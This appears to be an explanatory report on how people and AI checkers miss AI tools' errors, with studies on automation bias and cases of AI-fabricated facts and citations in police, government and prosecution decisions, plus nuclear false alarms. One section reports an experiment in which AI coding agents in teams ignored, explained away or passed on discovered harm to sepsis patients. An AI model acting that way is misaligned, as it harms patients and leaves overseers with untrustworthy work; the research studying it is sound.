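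Experienced people catch more of a tool's errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

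Unlike upstream tools, ChatGPT and the supposed mammogram reader recommended an answer. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the image again, but a doctor who reads a summary may not have the file open or have time to search it. Doctors could well miss omissions in summaries more often than these experiments suggest.

### Caseworkers with a faulty chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles on 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, a US benefit that helps poor households buy food. A control group of 31 answered without AI, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers decided in advance how many suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

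Caseworkers got 49% of the questions right alone, 57% with the worst chatbots (53–73% accurate) and 76% with the best (96–100% accurate). Even a chatbot that was often wrong helped on average, but its wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate on the questions where they appeared. The table shows how often caseworkers answered correctly on the 35 questions for which some of them saw a wrong suggestion.

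| Difficulty | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| Medium (11 questions) | 22% | 54% | 79% |
| Hard (20 questions) | 13% | 22% | 68% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points and a right one raised it by only 10. A chatbot would have to be right about 80% of the time on easy questions to avoid lowering accuracy overall, since 45 ÷ (45 + 10) is about 0.8. On hard questions, being right one time in six would be enough. The 80% figure is rough because it comes from only four questions. But most doctors also summarise short letters well unaided, so a tool for that job may have to be very accurate before it is better than no tool.

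The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They also rejected many correct suggestions. With the best chatbots, they would have scored at least 96% by always agreeing, 20 points more than they did. Participants in *Confirmation bias* (2025) also did worse than the AI alone. They improved from 55% to 71% after interacting with a language model, but the model scored 75% by itself. Simply telling people to be more suspicious could therefore make them reject more good advice as well as bad.

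### Where review worked

People catch many errors in some settings. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors may be easier to catch than errors in a summary, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence and the doctor may remember what they said.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary practice that was also reassuring. Some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. A program that tried to distinguish their notes from those of doctors without PreA did little better than chance, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers see this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. It is weaker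 evidence that they would have caught its errors, because if PreA mostly agreed with what they already thought, copying it would have barely changed their notes or decisions.

### What helps people notice

One remedy is to link each statement to its source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 doctors and a tool that searches medical texts on skin diseases. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the tool's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

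The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When a doctor had been wrong and the tool was right, the doctor adopted the tool's answer 77% of the time if a passage seemed to support it and 34% of the time otherwise.

The passages also made bad answers more convincing. When doctors had been right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if no passage seemed to support the tool, but only 35% if one did. Chanda and colleagues think a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look verified without proving it. The two percentages are based on only 25 and 23 decisions, and the errors were the tool's own, not planted. The questions with misleading passages may also have been harder. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that adding links to a summary will lower the miss rate.

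Another remedy is to have people form a view before they see the output. The doctors in this experiment did so on every question, and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where the tool was wrong. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared consulting an AI before and after giving one's own view, in a trial with 70 US doctors. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85% on difficult diagnostic cases, those who gave their own view first scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, but the doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

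Forming a view first may still be useful. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so doctors usually gained by following it. An independent view matters most when the AI is wrong, and Everett and colleagues did not plant errors to test that.

Explanations have not reliably helped people catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A tool could instead show a confidence score with each answer, so that readers know which answers to check. Gosciak and colleagues recommend testing well-calibrated scores, but warn that these may not improve accuracy if people and models make similar errors. General warnings about a chatbot's limits could also make people distrust its correct answers.

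A hospital could also plant test errors in a few summaries, tell staff that it does so, and correct any that staff miss before they affect a patient. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Doctors would have more reason to keep checking if they found an error more often than once in 44 hours. The hospital could also use the planted errors to estimate how often doctors miss real ones. If doctors missed 40 of 100 planted errors, the true miss rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 30% and 50%. The planted errors would need to include omissions, because a test made up of obvious false statements would underestimate the miss rate.

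### Whether a second AI can do the checking

A second AI can compare every summary with the whole file without getting tired or bored, and some evidence favours using one. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a language model graded answers to patients' questions about surgery, and its grades closely matched those of doctors. But the paper warns that an AI may make the same errors as the AI it evaluates.

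An AI checker can miss another model's errors because developers train different models on much of the same text. Suppose a drug's recommended dose has changed, and hundreds of web pages give the old dose while only a few give the new one. A summariser may replace the new dose with the old one, and a checker trained on the same pages may miss the error. Developers also train models to prefer similar kinds of answers, so a checker may accept another model's mistake when it is fluently written. Errors overlap even more when the same model does the checking. GPT-5.4 screened a set of studies about gaze twice and missed the same 41 or so eligible studies both times.

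Separate development doesn't guarantee independent errors either, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

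Amoei and colleagues illustrate the effect with a hypothetical hospital that gives a doctor and a model the same 1,000 cases. The doctor is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%). Instead, both are wrong in 1.5%, so a hospital that assumed independence would expect only about half as many shared errors as it got. The model is still right in 84% of the cases that the doctor gets wrong, so it could be a useful second reader.

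A person may be a better check on a model than another model. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written medical cases in which doctors' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. Using several models works better for checking references, since Naser found that different models rarely invent the same reference.

A checker also loses its independence if it sees the first answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the researchers told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view. According to Amoei and colleagues, in a later analysis of 58 cases, the AI repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the doctor, but in only 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants a second opinion from an AI should therefore give it the patient's file without the doctor's conclusion.

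An AI checker that sees only the finished medical record may also accept an error partly because it appears in a medical record. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes how researchers added one fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries and showed them to language models. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) reports that the 20 models tested were more easily misled by realistic discharge notes than by false claims in social media conversations.

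### AI agents that check less in teams

Adding AI agents can even reduce checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

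With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two less capable models.

Records of the agents' work suggest that teams did worse because they were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was sending sepsis patients home. They were also less likely to fix the problem when they did discover it. Some agents ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all the models, a single agent's program caught a share of sepsis cases 24 percentage points higher than a team's. When the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank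 to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably fix the problem, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole program, then make one coding agent responsible for meeting them, with the power to change any part of the code.

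Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in a second task, building a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. With every model except Opus 4.6, the same remedy brought teams close to the level of a single agent. In both tasks, safer programs did worse on the business goal, so the scores partly reflect which goal the agents favoured, not only how carefully they checked.

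The experiment did not test people, who may respond differently. But a hospital could cheaply try the same remedy by making one pharmacist responsible for checking high-risk patients' summaries against their files, with the time to do it and the authority to stop a prescription.

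## Decisions that rested on a tool's error

An error was pivotal if people would have decided differently without it. Suppose a council closes a bridge after reading an AI-written report of a crack that doesn't exist. The error caused the closure if the council would otherwise have kept the bridge open. But if councillors had already voted to close it because of flooding, the false report only gave them another reason to announce.

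Dates can show that an error appeared too late to have caused a decision. Even if the error came first, the council may have had enough reasons without it. When one body proposes a decision and another approves it, an invented fact may make no difference to the proposer, who has already decided, but still persuade the approver.

### The football match that never took place

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police had to plan for a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The city council's Safety Advisory Group, which includes the police, advised Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee examined the ban in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), as did Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). The sequence of events below comes from the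 two reports together.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October | The force asks Dutch police about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
| 7 October | Officers brief the advisory group orally, without material inaccuracies apart from one about burning flags |
| 8 October | The commander in charge recommends that the group review whether away fans should attend |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks for a "slightly more clear rationale" |
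| 10 October | The commander replies with a letter that contains false claims about Amsterdam, some from an AI search |
| 16 October | The group advises a ban |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using a police report that mentions an invented match |
| 6 November | Villa play Maccabi without away fans |

The report said that Maccabi had last visited Britain to play West Ham United on 9 November 2023. Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web, had invented the match. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision to ban Maccabi* attributes the ban to this error, but the group had advised the ban eight days before it received the report, so the error could at most have helped to keep the ban in place.

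The false claims about Amsterdam are more likely to have affected the decision. The police at first planned for away fans to attend, and the MPs call the force's assessment of the Amsterdam disorder the "tipping point". The MPs also saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about the disorder came from a Copilot query.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October, including the claim about the West Ham match. The police wrote that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had torn down Palestinian flags, seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers and thrown members of the public into the river. Official Dutch reports recorded three flag incidents and one reported assault on a taxi driver, and the person who ended up in the water was a Maccabi supporter.

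People made some of the errors without AI. The report gave the number of Dutch officers deployed as 5,000, although the force's own records showed about 2,000 and the Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors it was 1,200. The Dutch also said they had mentioned 5,000 officers to the force, but in reference to a match in Paris. The chief constable later described the figure as a "professional assumption".

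The force probably already preferred a ban when it sent the letter of 10 October, because the chair had asked the day before for reasons to support that preference. We don't know when staff first consulted Copilot, so its claims could have influenced the police earlier. Cooke thinks the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose their recommendation. The advisory group received the letter before it decided, although the officers who briefed it on 16 October did not repeat the false claims. The claims may therefore have influenced the group more than they influenced the police.

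Both also had reasons that didn't depend on Amsterdam. The police had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" against the visitors, and remembered serious disorder by Legia Warsaw fans in 2023. Cooke concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. The MPs agreed and found that the force had selected evidence partly to justify the ban. On this evidence, the imaginary match lent support to the decision but didn't cause it. The AI-derived claims about Amsterdam may have contributed, though nobody can say whether the group would have decided differently without them.

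The chair's request for a clearer rationale should have worked as a check, but it gave officers who already favoured a ban a reason to look for more support. The MPs say the force was able to "further harden" its evidence until it included false claims. An AI search tool is badly suited to this situation because it can readily produce a plausible supporting claim, whether or not the claim is true.

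The errors also bypassed the force's normal checks. Some of the report's material had not gone through the dedicated intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help write it. The report repeated claims from the earlier letter, so a member of the advisory group who read both could have thought the claims came from two separate sources. An officer told the inspectors that the force then based its main media messages on the report.

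### How the police explained the error

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave MPs two wrong explanations before the right one. On 1 December he attributed the West Ham match to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to correct this and apologise. Carey reports in *Police missed 'global consequences' of Birmingham ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* that Guildford said he had believed the Google explanation until the previous Friday.

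The MPs concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled them. Further evidence from the force suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first tell Guildford about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The home secretary said on 14 January that she had lost confidence in him (Kapoor and Pollard, 2026, *UK police admit 'mistakes' over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*), and he retired within days.

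The Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC (2026), opened an investigation on 19 January. In an update on 26 August, the IOPC said it was investigating a senior officer, a staff member and Guildford for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The misconduct notices do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow. The IOPC also said the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, which is hard to reconcile with the date the group first advised a ban.

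### Seven citations for a grant condition

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) changed the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Applicants now had to teach "body literacy", which HHS described as understanding how a healthy body functions. The funding notices cited seven articles on the subject. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued, and one of their lawyers looked up each article.

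Five of the seven did not exist as cited. Two appeared to be entirely invented, and three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), the real articles did not support HHS's claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, but HHS cited it for a claim about how adolescents make decisions about sex.

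Judge Christopher Cooper discussed the articles in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) and called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this from the pattern of errors and made no finding about which tool HHS staff had used.

The citations played a small part in his reasoning. American courts can set aside a government agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious", which means that the agency must act reasonably and explain why. The judge found that the new policy would probably fail this test for several reasons:

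- Some conditions were too vague to follow. HHS forbade grant recipients to "normalize" sexual activity among minors but did not define the term.
- HHS required an abstinence-only approach without addressing evidence that it doesn't work. Congress had also set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence programmes, which suggests that it did not want this programme limited to them.
- HHS offered no adequate reason to require body literacy. Its own notices mentioned a "near absence" of educational standards on the subject.
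- HHS departed sharply from its earlier policy without acknowledging the change. For example, it cut projects from five years to two, having previously argued that a shorter period was not enough.

The law requires three-quarters of the grant money to go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. The judge doubted that anyone could repeat a body-literacy programme, since the evidence he had indicated that none met the new conditions. He did not decide that question because the case on reasonableness was already strong enough.

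HHS probably didn't adopt its policy because of the false citations. It had issued a notice with several of the same restrictions in July 2025, and another judge struck that notice down in October, partly because it lacked a reasoned explanation. The requirement to teach body literacy was new, and outsiders don't know how officials chose it. A chatbot's account of invented research could have made the idea look better supported than it was. But officials who knew that hardly any standards existed probably weren't relying on a large body of research.

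The false citations probably did not decide the lawsuit either. If HHS had deleted all seven references, its policy would still have had vague terms, no adequate explanation and an unacknowledged change of direction. Crosscheck's claim that HHS built its policy on nonexistent citations therefore goes further than the opinion.

Even so, a false justification can have legal consequences when the law requires a real one. Courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted. At the hearing, the government's lawyer described a milder policy in which not every programme had to cover abstinence or body literacy. The judge refused to rely on this description because it was not in the notices. By the same rule, HHS could not defend the notices with genuine studies it found afterwards, although it could issue new notices that cited them.

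*Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS on 19 August from implementing the policy until a final ruling. Applications under the new conditions had closed on 23 July, so HHS could have started paying out the money at any time. Cooper did not restore the grants that HHS had terminated in June, because it was unclear whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims had the power to do so. One of the plaintiffs had already begun laying off staff. By 1 September HHS had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Crosscheck.

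### Consultants' reports and official documents

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte had to correct reports for two governments (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). One of them, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, was short of nurses and doctors and had paid just under $1.6 million for a 526-page report on its health workforce. A local news outlet, the *Independent*, found that the report cited invented papers and used some of them in its cost-effectiveness analyses. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of citations and that correcting them did not affect the findings.

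Deloitte's $290,000 report on Australia's welfare system cited nonexistent papers and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had to refund part of the fee.

A finding can still hold without one of its references if other evidence supports it, but removing an invented paper that supplied a number for a calculation may change the result. Suppose a province considers paying 1,000 nurses a $5,000 bonus to stay, and replacing a nurse who leaves costs $50,000. The bonuses cost $5 million, so they pay for themselves if they prevent 100 departures. A report recommends the bonuses, citing an invented paper for its estimate that they would prevent 150. If real studies support an estimate of 120, the recommendation stands, but if they support only 60, the province should not pay the bonuses. The firm that wrote the report can't settle this by saying its recommendation stands, because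 someone has to replace the number and repeat the calculation.

We also need to know what the government did with the report. Paoli doesn't identify a decision that either government based on the false references.

The US government's 2025 report on children's health also cited studies that did not exist. Reporters at the news site NOTUS discovered this, and the White House blamed formatting. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) notes that federal health policy had rested on suspected AI citations before the body-literacy case. "Rested" may be too strong for the children's report, because the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had campaigned on many of its themes for years.

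Bhattacharya (2026) reports in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* that AI-generated text and citations have slipped into official documents in other countries too, including a draft AI policy in South Africa. Publishing a draft at least gives outsiders a chance to find the errors before anyone acts on them.

### An imaginary precedent in a decision to prosecute

Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes the prosecution in London of a boy, now 14, for an offence he allegedly committed at 11. His solicitors asked the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to review its decision to charge him. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue, and the prosecutor's record of the decision referred three times to a Court of Appeal case that does not exist. The chief crown prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later.

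The *Guardian* understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. According to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a summary in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, the prosecutor said she had meant a different, real judgment from 15 years earlier. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error did not affect the outcome, as *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) also reports.

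A court can find that a prosecution may lawfully continue without knowing whether the prosecutor would have dropped it if she had never seen the false precedent. She referred to the precedent three times, which suggests that she gave it some weight. But if she did have in mind a real judgment with the same reasoning, the false one may have changed little except the case name she cited.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) apologised for citing invented precedents in an extradition case. Two of them appeared in its written grounds, and a junior barrister copied them into another document, according to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026). Nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to let the appeal go ahead. They were discovered before the main hearing, so they did not affect the judgment, as Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before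 High Court* reports. The CPS said that generative AI may have been the immediate source, but that the "operative cause" was its own failure to check.

### Who found the errors

In six of these cases we know who exposed the false claims, and each time it was someone outside the organisation that made them.

| False claims | Who exposed them | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Police claims about Amsterdam | *The Sunday Times* | The Dutch police's own account |
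| HHS's citations | A lawyer for the organisations suing HHS | Journals |
| Deloitte's Canadian citations | The *Independent* | Journals and the supposed authors |
| Deloitte's Australian citations | A researcher | Published papers and a court judgment |
| Citations in the US children's health report | Reporters at NOTUS | Published papers |
| The prosecutor's precedent | The boy's lawyers | Published judgments |

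Senior approval did not catch the error in two of these cases. The chief crown prosecutor confirmed a decision whose record contained the imaginary precedent, and the most senior level of West Midlands Police approved the report for the advisory group. A senior official may check whether the reasoning makes sense, which would not expose an invented precedent that fits the argument.

The people who found the errors had a reason to look for them. HHS's opponents wanted to stop the policy, and the boy's lawyers wanted to stop the prosecution. The Canadian newspaper could ask the listed authors whether they had written the works that Deloitte cited. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy, said that the paper with her name on it did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people listed as its authors.

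How quickly outsiders found an error depended partly on when they could see it. The imaginary precedent stayed in the CPS's record for more than five months before the CPS disclosed it on 7 October. The boy's lawyers then found the error in time for the judges to address it in a judgment later that month.

Outsiders could establish that the West Ham match never took place, but could not easily tell where the error came from. The force's leaders had denied using AI, and a fixture list would not have shown whether that was true. The inspectors learned about Copilot from someone they interviewed, and without that interview the error might have been attributed to a careless Google search.

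### Why some errors never become public

Outsiders can expose an error only if they can see the document and have something to compare it with. Anyone can search for a journal article, a court judgment or a football result, but the files needed to spot omissions in summaries are often confidential.

Publicly known errors are a poor sample of all errors because outsiders notice some kinds more easily than others. Suppose the documents behind a year's public decisions contain 100 fabricated references and 900 serious omissions. Outsiders obtain one document in five, and in those they notice half of the fabricated references but only one in a hundred of the omissions. The public then hears about 10 fabricated references (100 × 1/5 × 1/2) and about two omissions (900 × 1/5 × 1/100). Fabricated references make up about five-sixths of the known errors but only a tenth of all errors.

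The errors that are easiest to find, such as false references, may also be the least likely to have changed a decision. People often add references to support an argument they have already made, whereas an official usually reads a summary before deciding, so an error in the summary could more easily affect the decision. The evidence does not establish that the decision in any of the confirmed cases above would have gone the other way without the error, so it is fair to call the harm unproven. But those cases mostly involve references and background facts, so we can learn little from them about summaries that leave out a patient's allergy. They are also not evidence that many such harms remain hidden.

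Court cases are also a biased sample. A judge who discovers that a precedent is imaginary will disregard it, so when a judgment mentions an imaginary precedent, it usually records that the precedent made no difference. If the judge doesn't notice, the imaginary precedent looks like any other in the judgment. Researchers can therefore use published judgments to find errors that courts caught, but not to estimate how often an uncaught error changes the result.

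Counts of these cases have the same weakness. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that his longer-running British list has reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases. Lee told the *Guardian* that the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg" because many lower courts never publish their decisions. The same article, quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), says that most of this year's errors came from people who represented themselves, often in employment tribunals. They may make more errors than lawyers do, but their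 opponents may also be more likely to check.

One case the Bureau found involved a victim statement rather than a false reference. A police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case and asked for a victim statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal condemned this but dismissed the offender's application to challenge a four-year sentence. The officer's instruction to Copilot exposed the problem, which no database would have revealed because the statement could have been moving and accurate in every detail.

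When AI tools sort people, their errors can be equally hard for outsiders to see. According to unconfirmed reports, an AI tool at the US immigration agency sent some recruits to the wrong training. If so, the error directly determined what happened to those recruits, unlike a reference added to a finished argument. An outsider would need both the recruits' applications and their training records to discover the error, and a recruit in the wrong course might not know that a tool had chosen it.

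A patient harmed by a faulty summary faces a similar difficulty. The patient would need to obtain the summary and the full file, notice that the summary left out the allergy, and show that the doctor relied on it when choosing the drug. If the hospital kept only the final note, and not the tool's output or the doctor's edits, even a careful investigator may conclude that the doctor forgot the allergy.

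## When the decision could be catastrophic: nuclear warning and the safety testing of AI

A false warning of nuclear attack could lead a president to order a retaliation that kills millions. The president would learn of an attack through a chain of sensors, computers and screens. In 1979 and 1980, long before modern AI, faults in minor parts of the American chain put Soviet missiles that did not exist on the screens. Declassified records show how far each error got through the chain and what stopped it.

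### A simulated attack on live screens

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, analysed satellite and radar data at its base in Colorado and sent the results to other command posts. On 9 November 1979 its staff were testing the computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. It appeared at the same time at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. According to a later National Security Archive publication, the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

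NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. Officers cancelled the alert because the radars and satellites showed no sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

Nobody found the exact cause. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD then built a separate $16 million test facility so that staff no longer had to test software on the live system.

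### A faulty chip

In June 1980, a 46-cent chip failed in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to check that the lines worked. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reconstructs the alarm of 3 June from several official accounts, which differ in places.

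| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command posts |
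| 24 | The duty officer upgrades it to a conference for senior commanders |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD could not see the error it was sending because its own screen received the data by another route and showed no missiles (U.S. Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980).

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Armed Services Committee. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they report that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers.

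The last two clues were partly luck, because the chip inserted its 2s at random. In 1979 several command posts had seen the same simulated attack, so their screens agreed because the error came from a shared source. The sensors were the only check that worked in both alarms. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars track the missile itself, so one fault is unlikely to affect both. For missiles from submarines, the sensors sent their data to every command post both directly and through NORAD.

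The Pacific Command's plane took off even after NORAD had judged the data false, because a conference of senior commanders triggered the takeoff. On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The 2s reappeared, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines.

During one alarm, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at 3 a.m. and heard that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was about to phone Carter when he learned in another call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the time of the call better, since that alarm ran from about 2:25 to 2:58 a.m. in Washington.

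Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June, because people had correctly judged the data at every step. GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if political tensions had been serious. The sensors would still have shown no attack, but officers might have been less willing to wait.

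Hart and Goldwater also counted 3,703 routine conferences at the command posts from January 1979 to June 1980, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a conference of senior commanders. A decaying rocket body caused one, a Soviet training launch caused another, and the simulation and the chip caused the other two. Half of the most serious alarms therefore came from the warning system's own equipment.

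### What a pledge of human control covers

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point.

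The pledge rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it does not cover the tools that sort satellite data, translate intercepted messages or summarise intelligence for the person who decides. Suppose a translation tool turns "the regiment will rehearse a launch" into "the regiment will launch", and a president orders a strike after reading it. Both governments would still have complied with the pledge, because a human made the decision.

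People were also in control throughout the alarms of 1979 and 1980, and they still started bombers' engines because of a faulty chip. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees very little. Operators gave great weight to a screen of random numbers even though they could see the sensor data. If the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its assessment.

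The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) similarly argues that, with current tools, it is unclear what counts as meaningful human control if leaders rely on AI-written assessments, or if AI speeds up a crisis so much that they cannot keep up without it. The organisation, which works to reduce nuclear risks, wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular independent reviews that cover AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

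It is hard to tell how far AI has already entered nuclear warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls AI's role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality". Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, describe nuclear uses as "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But AI used in intelligence analysis may still affect nuclear decisions, since the same analysts' reports could inform a president in a nuclear crisis.

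### Whether AI could reduce false alarms

Better sorting could also make nuclear war less likely. The command posts assessed 147 possible threats in 18 months, or about two a week. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could help with nuclear warning. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could detect when a sensor is behaving oddly, or compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles. The satellite system already made a simpler version of this comparison in 1980.

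A program that looked for inconsistencies might well have caught the chip's errors, which at one point included a report to the Pentagon that 220 missiles had already landed. The 1979 simulation would have been harder to catch this way because its designers meant it to resemble an attack, and only a comparison with the sensor data would have exposed it.

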